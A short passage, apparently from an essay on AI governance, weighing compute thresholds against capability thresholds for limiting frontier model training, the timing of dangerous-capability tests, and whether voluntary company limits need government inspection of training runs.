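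A regulator could instead limit dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a defended network. These limits would match the danger better than limits on perplexity, but someone would have to build and run the tests. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis rate compute thresholds as ready for use and capability thresholds as needing significant further work. A developer can also measure such an ability only once the model has it, and by then the weights could be stolen. Testing at regular intervals during training would reduce that risk, provided the developer stopped in time.

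In Pachocki's version, each company would adopt the limits for itself, and nobody would enforce them. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian researcher on online learning, dismissed Altman and Brockman's article as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies publish their measurements, because outsiders could then see when a company broke its promise. But if a company stopped at a limit, others would soon pass it, including developers of open-weight models that were only about three months behind. Companies therefore have good reason to want governments to limit their competitors too, and governments would then need some way to inspect training runs.
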